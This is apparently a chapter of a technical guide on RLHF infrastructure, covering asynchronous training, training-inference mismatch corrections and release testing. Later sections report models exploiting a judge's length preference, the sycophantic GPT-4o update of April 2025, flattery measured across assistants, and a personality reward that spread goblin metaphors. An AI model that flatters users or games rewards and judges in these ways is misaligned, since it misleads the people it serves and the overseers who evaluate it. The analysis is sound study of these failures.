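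### What an inference engine does differently

Training software is good at processing whole, existing answers. An inference engine is a separate program built only to generate text. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared vLLM, a popular inference engine, with Hugging Face's transformers, a popular training library. vLLM generated text 12 times as fast with a 7-billion-parameter model, and the gap widened as models grew.

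An engine is fast partly because it stores intermediate results. In every attention block, the model calculates a key and a value for each token, which are lists of numbers it uses to find and read relevant earlier text when processing later tokens. They stay the same as the answer grows, so the engine keeps them in a key-value cache. In ChatGLM's preference data, the prompt and earlier conversation average 418 tokens. Writing a 380-token answer after a context of that length means processing about 800 tokens with a cache, but about 231,000 without one, because the model would process the entire text again for each new token.

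Training libraries can usually store keys and values too, but vLLM wastes less memory. It assigns memory in small blocks as answers grow, so it can work on more answers each time it reads the model's weights.

Engines also use continuous batching, which means starting a new prompt whenever a place in the batch becomes free. Suppose an engine has room for four answers at a time and must write two batches of four, each with three answers of 100 tokens and one of 500. Working batch by batch takes 500 steps per batch, or 1,000 in total, and most places are empty for most of that time. With continuous batching, the engine finishes all eight answers in 700 steps.

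### One cycle between trainer and engine

With a separate engine, each training iteration has five steps:

1. The trainer copies its latest weights to the engine.
2. The engine writes answers to a batch of prompts and records the probability of each token.
3. The reward model scores the answers.
4. The system sends the answers, scores and probabilities to the trainer.
5. The trainer calculates the advantages and updates the policy.

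Copying the weights can be slow. *LlamaRL* (2025), which describes Meta's training system, cites a measurement of 111 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model in OpenRLHF and estimates more than 900 seconds for a 405-billion-parameter model. Reloading the weights into the engine took most of that time. Meta's system writes them directly from one GPU's memory to another's and takes about 2 seconds, even for models of around a terabyte.

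Errors can also arise when the engine sends its output back to the trainer as text. The trainer then has to split the text into tokens again and may do so differently, for example by splitting "hostels" into two tokens when the engine generated it as one. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by passing the token IDs instead.

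They also point out that the engine must report the probabilities it actually drew from. Hou and colleagues set top-p to 0.9, apparently for their rollouts, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach 90%. If those probabilities add up to exactly 90%, a token with a probability of 45% is drawn 50% of the time. Reporting 45% would make the trainer's calculations slightly wrong.

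### Waiting for the longest answer

In this cycle, the trainer can't start until the last answer in the batch is finished. Continuous batching keeps the engine busy while prompts are waiting, but once they run out, more and more of its capacity sits idle. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's account of its reasoning models, reports that the longest answers can take up to five times as long as the shortest. A slide presentation of *AReaL*, another training system, gives a more extreme example, in which one two-hour answer holds up a batch of ten-minute ones. A GPU with only ten-minute answers to generate would be idle for 92% of the two hours.

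Training on whichever answers finish first would avoid waiting for the rest, but it would fill the early batches with short answers. If thorough itineraries take longer to write, the policy would train on too few of them. *Magistral* therefore requires the system to keep the mix of answer lengths unbiased.

### Asynchronous training

Asynchronous training removes the wait by running generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs. While the trainer updates the policy on batch 1, the engine generates the answers for batch 2 with the weights it already has. Those answers are therefore one update old by the time the trainer uses them. Researchers call such answers stale, or off-policy.

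If generation takes G seconds and training takes T seconds, a system that alternates between them needs G + T seconds per cycle, while an asynchronous one needs only the longer of the two. The speedup is therefore at most a factor of 2, when G and T are equal. In a mathematics run that Noukhovitch and colleagues timed on four GPUs, generation took 12.2 seconds, checking the answers 0.1 and training 12.8. Running generation and training at the same time cut the cycle from 25.5 seconds to 15.1, a speedup of 1.7 times. Without overhead, the cycle would have taken about 12.9 seconds.

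This calculation assumes that each group of GPUs does only one job and sits idle during the other. A synchronous system that uses every GPU for both jobs wastes less time, so making it asynchronous would save less. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that well-optimised synchronous software probably outperforms their set-up.

Their paper is the main evidence on chat. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on human-written answers and trained a reward model on comparisons judged by GPT-4o. They then used online DPO, in which the policy writes new answers during training, the reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on the resulting pair with the DPO loss. GPT-4o compared the results with human-written answers:

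| Model | Win rate | Training time, relative to synchronous |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 31.8% | – |
| Synchronous online DPO | 57.2% | 100% |
| Asynchronous online DPO | 57.2% | 62% |

The paper reports this as 38% faster and the asynchronous mathematics run as 68% faster, but the first figure is the reduction in time and the second is the increase in speed. Measured as increases in speed, the gains are 62% and 69%. The matching win rates are encouraging, but GPT-4o both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so people might still notice a difference.

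### How stale the answers can be

To test larger delays, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They generated between 1 and 64 batches at a time before training on them, so the last batch could be up to 63 updates old. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgment. PPO did best with fresh answers and nearly as well with two batches, then got steadily worse as the number of batches grew. Online DPO was much less affected by stale answers and was the only method to learn a reasonable amount with 64 batches. Larger policies were also less affected, but making the reward model larger didn't help.

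In another experiment, the engine used idle generation time to write four answers to each prompt instead of two, and the policy trained on the best and the worst. This reached the same win rate 2.5 times as fast as synchronous training, but the policy drifted further from the SFT model. For a chat assistant, some of the speedup may therefore bring a higher risk of over-optimisation.

Training on stale answers usually requires an importance weight for each token, which is the probability the current policy gives the token divided by the probability the old policy gave it when writing the answer. If the old policy gave "hostel" a probability of 10% and the current one gives it 20%, the old policy wrote the word half as often as the current one would, so the weight is 2.

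PPO's clipped ratio starts from the same comparison, so the ratio for "hostel" would already be 2 before the update begins, well above the usual limit of 1.2. If the word had a positive advantage, it would contribute nothing to the update. *AReaL* (2025) uses a variant called decoupled PPO, which separates correcting for the old policy from limiting how far the new policy moves. A weight of 2 makes the correction, while the clipped ratio compares the new policy with a more recent version and so starts near 1.

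Large weights make training noisy. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

where *w* is each answer's weight. Eight answers with equal weights have an effective sample size of 8. If one has a weight of 20 and the other seven have weights of 0.5, it falls to 1.4, so that one answer almost entirely determines the update. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a collapse in this number reliably predicted noisy updates. Their method lowers the learning rate when it falls, and they report stable training with answers up to 128 updates old. Their tests covered mathematics, reasoning and tool use.

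### Asynchronous systems in 2025 and 2026

Most later systems were built for reasoning models, whose long answers increase the time lost to waiting. *AReaL* reports training up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems with the same number of GPUs, with equal or better results on mathematics and code. *LlamaRL* reports a speed-up of up to 10.7 times for a 405-billion-parameter policy, but compared with systems like DeepSpeed-Chat, which put everything on the same GPUs. Meta also gave the engine its own layout, lower-precision weights and faster weight transfers, so asynchrony accounts for only part of the gain. LlamaRL's set-up has no critic or reference model and scores answers with fixed rules, so its speed-up is a poor guide to the gain for RLHF.

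These systems handle half-written answers differently when new weights arrive. Magistral's engine switches to the new weights in under 5 seconds and carries on, so one answer can contain text from several versions of the policy. It keeps the keys and values calculated with the old weights, because Mistral's developers found recalculating them unnecessary. AReaL interrupts the answer, recalculates the keys and values, and resumes. The system in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets each generator finish its current small batch before changing weights, which avoids recalculation and mixed answers.

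Answers also become stale while they wait for the trainer, a delay that *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes from the time spent writing them. Methods that compare answers in groups, such as GRPO, add to the wait because the trainer can't use any answer until the whole group is complete (*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Magistral limits the number of finished answers in the queue, and AReaL stops accepting new requests when answers would become too old.

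The two stages can also overlap without any staleness. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a system where the trainer processes finished answers while the engine is still generating others. To stay on-policy, such a system has to keep the same weights until the whole batch is done, so it removes less of the waiting.

### Different probabilities from the same weights

Even when the engine has the latest weights, it doesn't calculate exactly the same probabilities as the trainer. The two programs add numbers in different orders and may round them differently. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. Software usually keeps running totals in a more precise format, so the differences are much smaller, but they build up over many layers. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement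 Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that they can change which token is most probable.

Small differences can add up over a long answer because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This table shows the ratio between the trainer's and the engine's probability for a whole answer. The last column assumes that each token's difference is random and independent, and gives the ratio for a deviation of one standard deviation:

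| Difference per token | Length of answer | Ratio if every difference has the same direction | Typical ratio if directions are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 380 tokens | 1.5 | 1.02 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 tokens | 22,000 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 380 tokens | 44 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 10,000 tokens | more than 10⁴³ | 2.7 |

Real differences are probably closer to random, but even a consistent bias of 0.1% matters over a long chain of reasoning. The average ChatGLM answer is short enough to limit the effect.

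The mismatch also undermines the proof that a baseline doesn't change the goal of training, because that proof assumes the answers come from the policy itself. Suppose the trainer gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, but the engine writes the first one 60% of the time. If both answers have an advantage of 1, neither is better, so the average push on the first answer's log-odds should be zero. Instead, it is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1. Li and colleagues discuss score centering, a correction that subtracts this push.

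The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models. A tiny numerical difference can change which expert the router selects, which then affects every later layer. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found occasional very large differences in a mixture-of-experts model, while those in an ordinary model stayed close to zero.

### Comparing the corrections

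**Truncated importance weighting** multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the trainer's probability for that token divided by the engine's, up to a cap. If the engine gives a token 10% and the trainer gives it 15%, the weight is 1.5. If the engine gives it 0.1% and the trainer 5%, the exact weight is 50, but a cap of 2 keeps that token from dominating the update. The cap reduces noise but leaves some of the error uncorrected. A related method, IcePop, ignores tokens whose weight falls outside a chosen range.

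**Matching numerical precision** reduces the differences themselves. One option is to run both programs in FP16, another 16-bit format, which rounds eight times as finely as bfloat16 but covers a narrower range of values. **Routing replay** records which experts the engine used for each token and makes the trainer use the same ones. It needs extra storage and applies only to mixture-of-experts models. A developer might combine the two methods, because the routers may still choose different experts with finer rounding, and replay doesn't remove the other rounding differences.

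Yu and colleagues tested several of these methods, though not routing replay, by training three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, from three runs each:

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact weights | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Truncated weights | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
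| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Calibrated weights | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

Calibrated weights, their own method, set a lower cap on the ratio for tokens that the trainer considers likely. By default, the cap is about 3.1 for a token with a probability of 10% and 1.2 for one with 90%. The cap varies because a fixed one mostly affects unlikely tokens, whose ratios change much more under the same numerical disturbance.

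The paper's method had the highest average on all three models, but most of the gaps were small. FP16 scored less than 0.3 points higher than no correction on each model. A badly chosen correction was far worse than none. Lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 reduced the first model's average from 31.4 to 8.9.

Li and colleagues show that the best correction depends on the cause. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, an arithmetic task, for 40 updates. In one test, the engine used 8-bit weights, a common way to speed up generation. In another, it kept its original weights for the entire run. Training without either problem reached an accuracy of 46.5%, up from 8.2%:

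| Correction | 8-bit engine | Stale weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The rounding error stays about the same size throughout training, so a simple correction can remove most of its effect. The error from stale weights grows, because each biased update moves the policy further from the engine's weights and makes the next update more biased. None of these corrections fully offset the effect of stale weights, so Li and colleagues propose copying new weights to the engine whenever the effective sample size falls below half the number of samples. In tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this prevented collapses that corrections to individual tokens had not prevented.

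In both comparisons, the models trained only on mathematics or arithmetic. Yu and colleagues also tested the trained Qwen1.5-MoE models on general knowledge and code. Calibrated weights again had the highest overall accuracy, but their lead over IcePop was within the variation between runs. None of these tests covered chat, so it is unclear how much the corrections would help a chat assistant. Chat answers are usually shorter, which limits how far the differences compound, but a mixture-of-experts assistant could still have large errors on individual tokens. A developer can check for these with almost no extra computation, by comparing the token probabilities the engine already records with those a PPO trainer normally calculates before the first update.

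## Testing and releasing an updated assistant

When a training run ends, developers must decide whether to replace the model people are using with the new one. They can't rely on the training reward to decide, because it keeps rising after the answers stop improving. They therefore compare the new model with an older one, first using AI judges and paid raters, then with a small share of real users. They usually average the results of each comparison, and the new model can have a better average despite a fault that the tests didn't cover.

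### How much ChatGLM improved

Hou and colleagues used both an AI judge and human raters. On AlignBench, the GPT-4-graded benchmark described earlier, PPO raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 6.37 to 6.75. The published figures fit a formula that gives equal weight to the average of the six language categories and the average of mathematics and logic. The language average rose by 0.46, with the largest gain in open questions (7.13 to 8.18). The reasoning average rose by 0.29, all of it from logic.

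If the difference between the two models' grades on a question has a standard deviation of about 2 points, as assumed earlier, the standard error of the overall gain is about 0.09. The gain is more than four times as large, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. A second PPO run might still have produced a different gain.

For the human test, Hou and colleagues collected 400 instructions in Chinese, 50 for each of eight kinds of task. Two evaluators compared the SFT and PPO answers to each one. The rules for ties were lenient, so that a win would mean a clear advantage. Every percentage published for a task is a multiple of 2, which suggests one combined verdict per prompt. Converted to counts, the results are:

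| Task | PPO better | Tie | SFT better | Gap in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 20 | 26 | 4 | 32 | 15 to 49 |
| Role play | 21 | 21 | 8 | 26 | 6 to 46 |
| Knowledge | 18 | 25 | 7 | 22 | 3 to 41 |
| Programming | 11 | 36 | 3 | 16 | 2 to 30 |
| Semantic extraction | 15 | 25 | 10 | 10 | −9 to 29 |
| Multilingual | 16 | 22 | 12 | 8 | −13 to 29 |
| Logic | 10 | 32 | 8 | 4 | −13 to 21 |
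| Mathematics | 8 | 35 | 7 | 2 | −13 to 17 |
| All | 119 | 222 | 59 | 15 | 9 to 21 |

The intervals are not from the paper. They come from counting a PPO win as 1, a tie as 0 and an SFT win as −1. If *w* and *l* are the shares of wins and losses among *n* prompts, the standard error of the gap is

√([w + l − (w − l)²] / n).

The paper's abstract reports "15% more wins", which means 15 percentage points. PPO won 30% of the comparisons and SFT 15%, so PPO won twice as often. The same result could also be reported as a 67% win rate if ties are left out, or 57.5% if they are split evenly. These figures are hard to compare with another developer's because the share of ties depends on the instructions to the evaluators.

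The overall gain is clear. In mathematics, the new model had 8 wins and 7 losses, a gain of one prompt, and reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 3,000 mathematics prompts. The programming gain is borderline. The new model had 11 wins and 3 losses, and 14 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 6% of the time. Hou and colleagues were surprised by this gain because their reward model has trouble finding errors in code. They explain that the prompts mostly asked for practical guidance, such as how to set up the Anaconda software on Linux, so the result is weak evidence of whether the new model writes better programs.

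Neither test was likely to reveal the invalid JSON or the forgotten name described earlier. Developers can check for invalid JSON directly, with little effort, by asking for JSON in a few hundred different ways and running every answer through a parser. If 1% of answers are invalid, 300 requests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Hou and colleagues also ran AlignBench with greedy decoding, which makes scores steadier but can miss faults that appear only in some sampled answers.

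### Whether longer answers explain the gain

PPO lengthened the 32-billion-parameter model's answers by an average of 74 tokens, or 24%. Since GPT-4 and people both tend to prefer longer answers, the added length could have inflated both sets of results.

The smaller model's AlignBench score rose by 0.32 with PPO while its answers became 7% shorter, so a preference for length can't explain the gain. Hou and colleagues obscure this result, which is some of their best evidence, by writing that all their trained models gave longer answers than the SFT versions. Their own token counts contradict that claim.

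Longer answers may still account for part of the gain at 32 billion parameters. If GPT-4 gave an extra 0.2 points for every 100 tokens, whatever they contained, the 74 extra tokens would account for about 0.15 of the 0.38-point gain. To estimate the actual effect of length, a developer could compare the difference in grade with the difference in length for each question, then estimate the gain for answers of equal length.

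Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, do this for AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark mentioned earlier. It has 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each of a model's answers with a baseline model's answer and gives the probability that the model's answer is better. Dubois and colleagues fit a formula to these probabilities:

logistic( θ + φ tanh(d/s) + ψ γ_x ).

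Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, and *s* is the standard deviation of *d* across the benchmark. The factor φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The last term accounts for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other. The tanh function levels off, so going from 1,000 extra words to 2,000 matters less than going from none to 1,000.

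Setting *d* to zero in the fitted formula and averaging the predictions over all the instructions gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose θ is −0.2, φ is 1 and a model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If the last term is ignored, the judge prefers the model's answer with a probability of 64%. Removing the length term lowers the probability to 45%, which makes the baseline the more likely winner.

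To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models to be as concise as possible or as detailed as possible, and compared the win rates:

| Model | Score | Concise | Usual | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (also the baseline) | Ordinary | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Ordinary | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| | Length-controlled | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |

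Without the correction for length, a one-line instruction changed the same model's score by 41 points. The correction removes most of this swing for GPT-4 Turbo but less of it for the older GPT-4. It also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. That improvement was measured on 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance. Open models that had been through RLHF fell the furthest in the corrected ranking. Dubois and colleagues think this is consistent with those models having exploited the judge's preference for length.

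A length-controlled score treats length as a bias even when the extra text is useful. If the longer Beijing itinerary covers all three days, the correction may give it too little credit. The correction can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues raised a score from 3.7% to 25.9% by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and leaving the best ones whole, and a safeguard in the fitting lowered it only to 12.2%. A developer with raters available could also have them compare pairs of similar length.

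### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of a bad update that passed a developer's tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff test many small training changes separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it for release. The April update combined candidate improvements, including better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

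The candidate went through several kinds of check:

| Check | What it covers | What happened in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Results were generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers thought that the model felt slightly off |
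| A/B test | A small number of users get the new model | Those users seemed to like it |

In an A/B test, the developer gives a new version to some users and compares their behaviour with that of the others. OpenAI looks at thumbs up and down, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI narrowed many candidates down to a handful. One of them, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Employees set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem,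 but OpenAI still released HH.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately about absurd flattery. One jokingly asked whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began returning to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

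### What went wrong in the update

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably contributed, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries similarly said, but more firmly, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

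OpenAI hasn't published a test that removes one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. But changes that are harmless separately could still cause harm when combined. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one under the original training, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.4 points towards flattery. With any one change, the flattering answer is still 0.6 points behind, and with any two it is 0.2 behind. With all three it leads by 0.2, and training starts to reinforce it. If the developer tested each change separately, it would find three models that flatter slightly more than before but all seem acceptable. The developer therefore has to repeat the behavioural tests on the combined model and include a test for flattery.

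The A/B test failed for a different reason. It measured whether users liked the answers, and users like flattering answers. A larger test would only have measured the same preference more precisely. Han and colleagues' experiment with Love reactions, described earlier, had a similar outcome, but they also tracked helpfulness and the share of answers containing "bye", so they could see what got worse as well as what improved.

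Averages also hide harm to a small number of people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, though this doesn't mean ChatGPT caused them. At that rate, an A/B group of 100,000 people would contain about 70 such users, and the average rating would hardly change even if the new model affected all of them badly. A developer would have to look for these conversations specifically, and at the time of the April update, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

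The rollback shows another weakness of comparing each version with the one before. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG, which it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If each update is a little more sycophantic than the last, each comparison shows only a small change, and the previous version is a poor one to return to. Scoring every release in the same way on a fixed set of prompts would show the accumulated change.

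### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before release, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add tests for sycophancy to the release process. It said it would announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

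The testers' unease was the only check that pointed to the problem, so giving it more weight seems right. But it is harder to act on than a number, because testers will also object to some harmless changes, and the developer has to find out which objections matter. One option is to measure the behavior that testers object to. If they say that a model praises everything, the developer can give it 200 business plans with obvious flaws and count how many it endorses. That would take a day or two and could be done before release.

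By August 2025, OpenAI was also training against sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy in conversations that resemble real use, and using that score as a reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests with real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

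If the same kind of grader supplied the reward and measured the result, some of this improvement may be over-optimisation, meaning that the model learned to avoid only the flattery that the grader detects. The system card doesn't show whether this happened. Human ratings of a sample of answers would be a better test.

The incentive that led to the April release also remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

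### Sycophancy in other assistants

The problem extends well beyond one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. They used three sets of prompts and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

- On 3,027 open requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more.
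- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The paper's headline finding is that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. Like ChatGLM's 15%, this seems to mean percentage points. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, and that rate is zero for the Reddit posts, so a relative increase can't be calculated for them. If the 49% does mean percentage points, the models endorsed the user in about 87% of requests for advice.

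Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total in the United States. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that challenged them. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the sycophantic model.

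These last figures closely match the signals that favoured HH, users' preferences and daily return. A developer who chooses models on these measures will tend to choose sycophantic ones, which partly harms people outside the conversation, who never rate it. The size of the effects is less certain because Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval. They had no neutral version, since participants tended to read neutral answers as approval.

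The Reddit posts would make a good release test because the forum's verdict on each one is known and a program can track the endorsement rate from one version to the next. To avoid depending on the norms of one forum, a developer could also describe the same quarrel from each side and count how often the model tells both people that they are right.

The study included GPT-4o, so it is weaker evidence about the newest assistants. Reports on those differ. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, mentions independent tests in which GPT-5.2 was much safer than GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions. But *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article by Губайловский for the Russian outlet TechInsider, describes a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of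 language models change over time. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. Both reports could be true if developers have dealt with the most dangerous conversations but everyday flattery persists.

### How one reward spread goblins through ChatGPT

Researchers had already named and studied flattery before April 2025, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that nobody would have thought to test for. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

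Users found GPT-5.1 overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. This didn't seem alarming at the time, but the increase was larger after GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the source.

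ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explains part of this. To find the other causes, OpenAI's researchers took answers generated during reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. Because these scores differ between answers to the same prompt, subtracting a baseline can't remove the difference, and training reinforces the creature mentions along with the rest of the answer.

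OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of the creatures became more common with the prompt, they also rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if the number of answers mentioning goblins had gone from 10 to 30 in every 1,000 with the prompt, it might have gone from 1 to 3 in every 10,000 without it. The model uses the same parameters in both cases, so a habit learned under one system prompt can carry over to another.

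Reusing the model's answers as training data probably spread the habit of mentioning goblins. Developers often collect good answers from reinforcement learning and use them for supervised fine-tuning of a later model. Some of the highly rated answers mentioned goblins, so the next model learned to do so from the start, and its own answers then mentioned them more. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

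No average quality score would have caught this, because a single goblin in an answer does no harm and may even be charming. The problem was the repetition across millions of conversations, which a rater who sees one answer at a time can't notice. A benchmark is also too small to detect the change. Suppose one answer in 10,000 mentioned a goblin before the 175% increase. In a test with 1,000 prompts, both the old and the new model would most likely mention none. In a million answers from real use, the count would rise from about 100 to 275, far too large a change to be chance, even if the developer checks 50,000 different words at once.

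A routine comparison of word frequencies between releases would therefore have found the goblins even if nobody had been looking for them, and breaking the counts down by personality would have pointed to the cause. A developer can run OpenAI's comparison of rewards even earlier, on the first few thousand answers from a training run, to look for any word or phrase that a reward favours regardless of the task. Someone then has to decide which results are faults, since a reward for cooking advice should favour the word "simmer".

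OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered such mentions out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding assistant, to curb these mentions.
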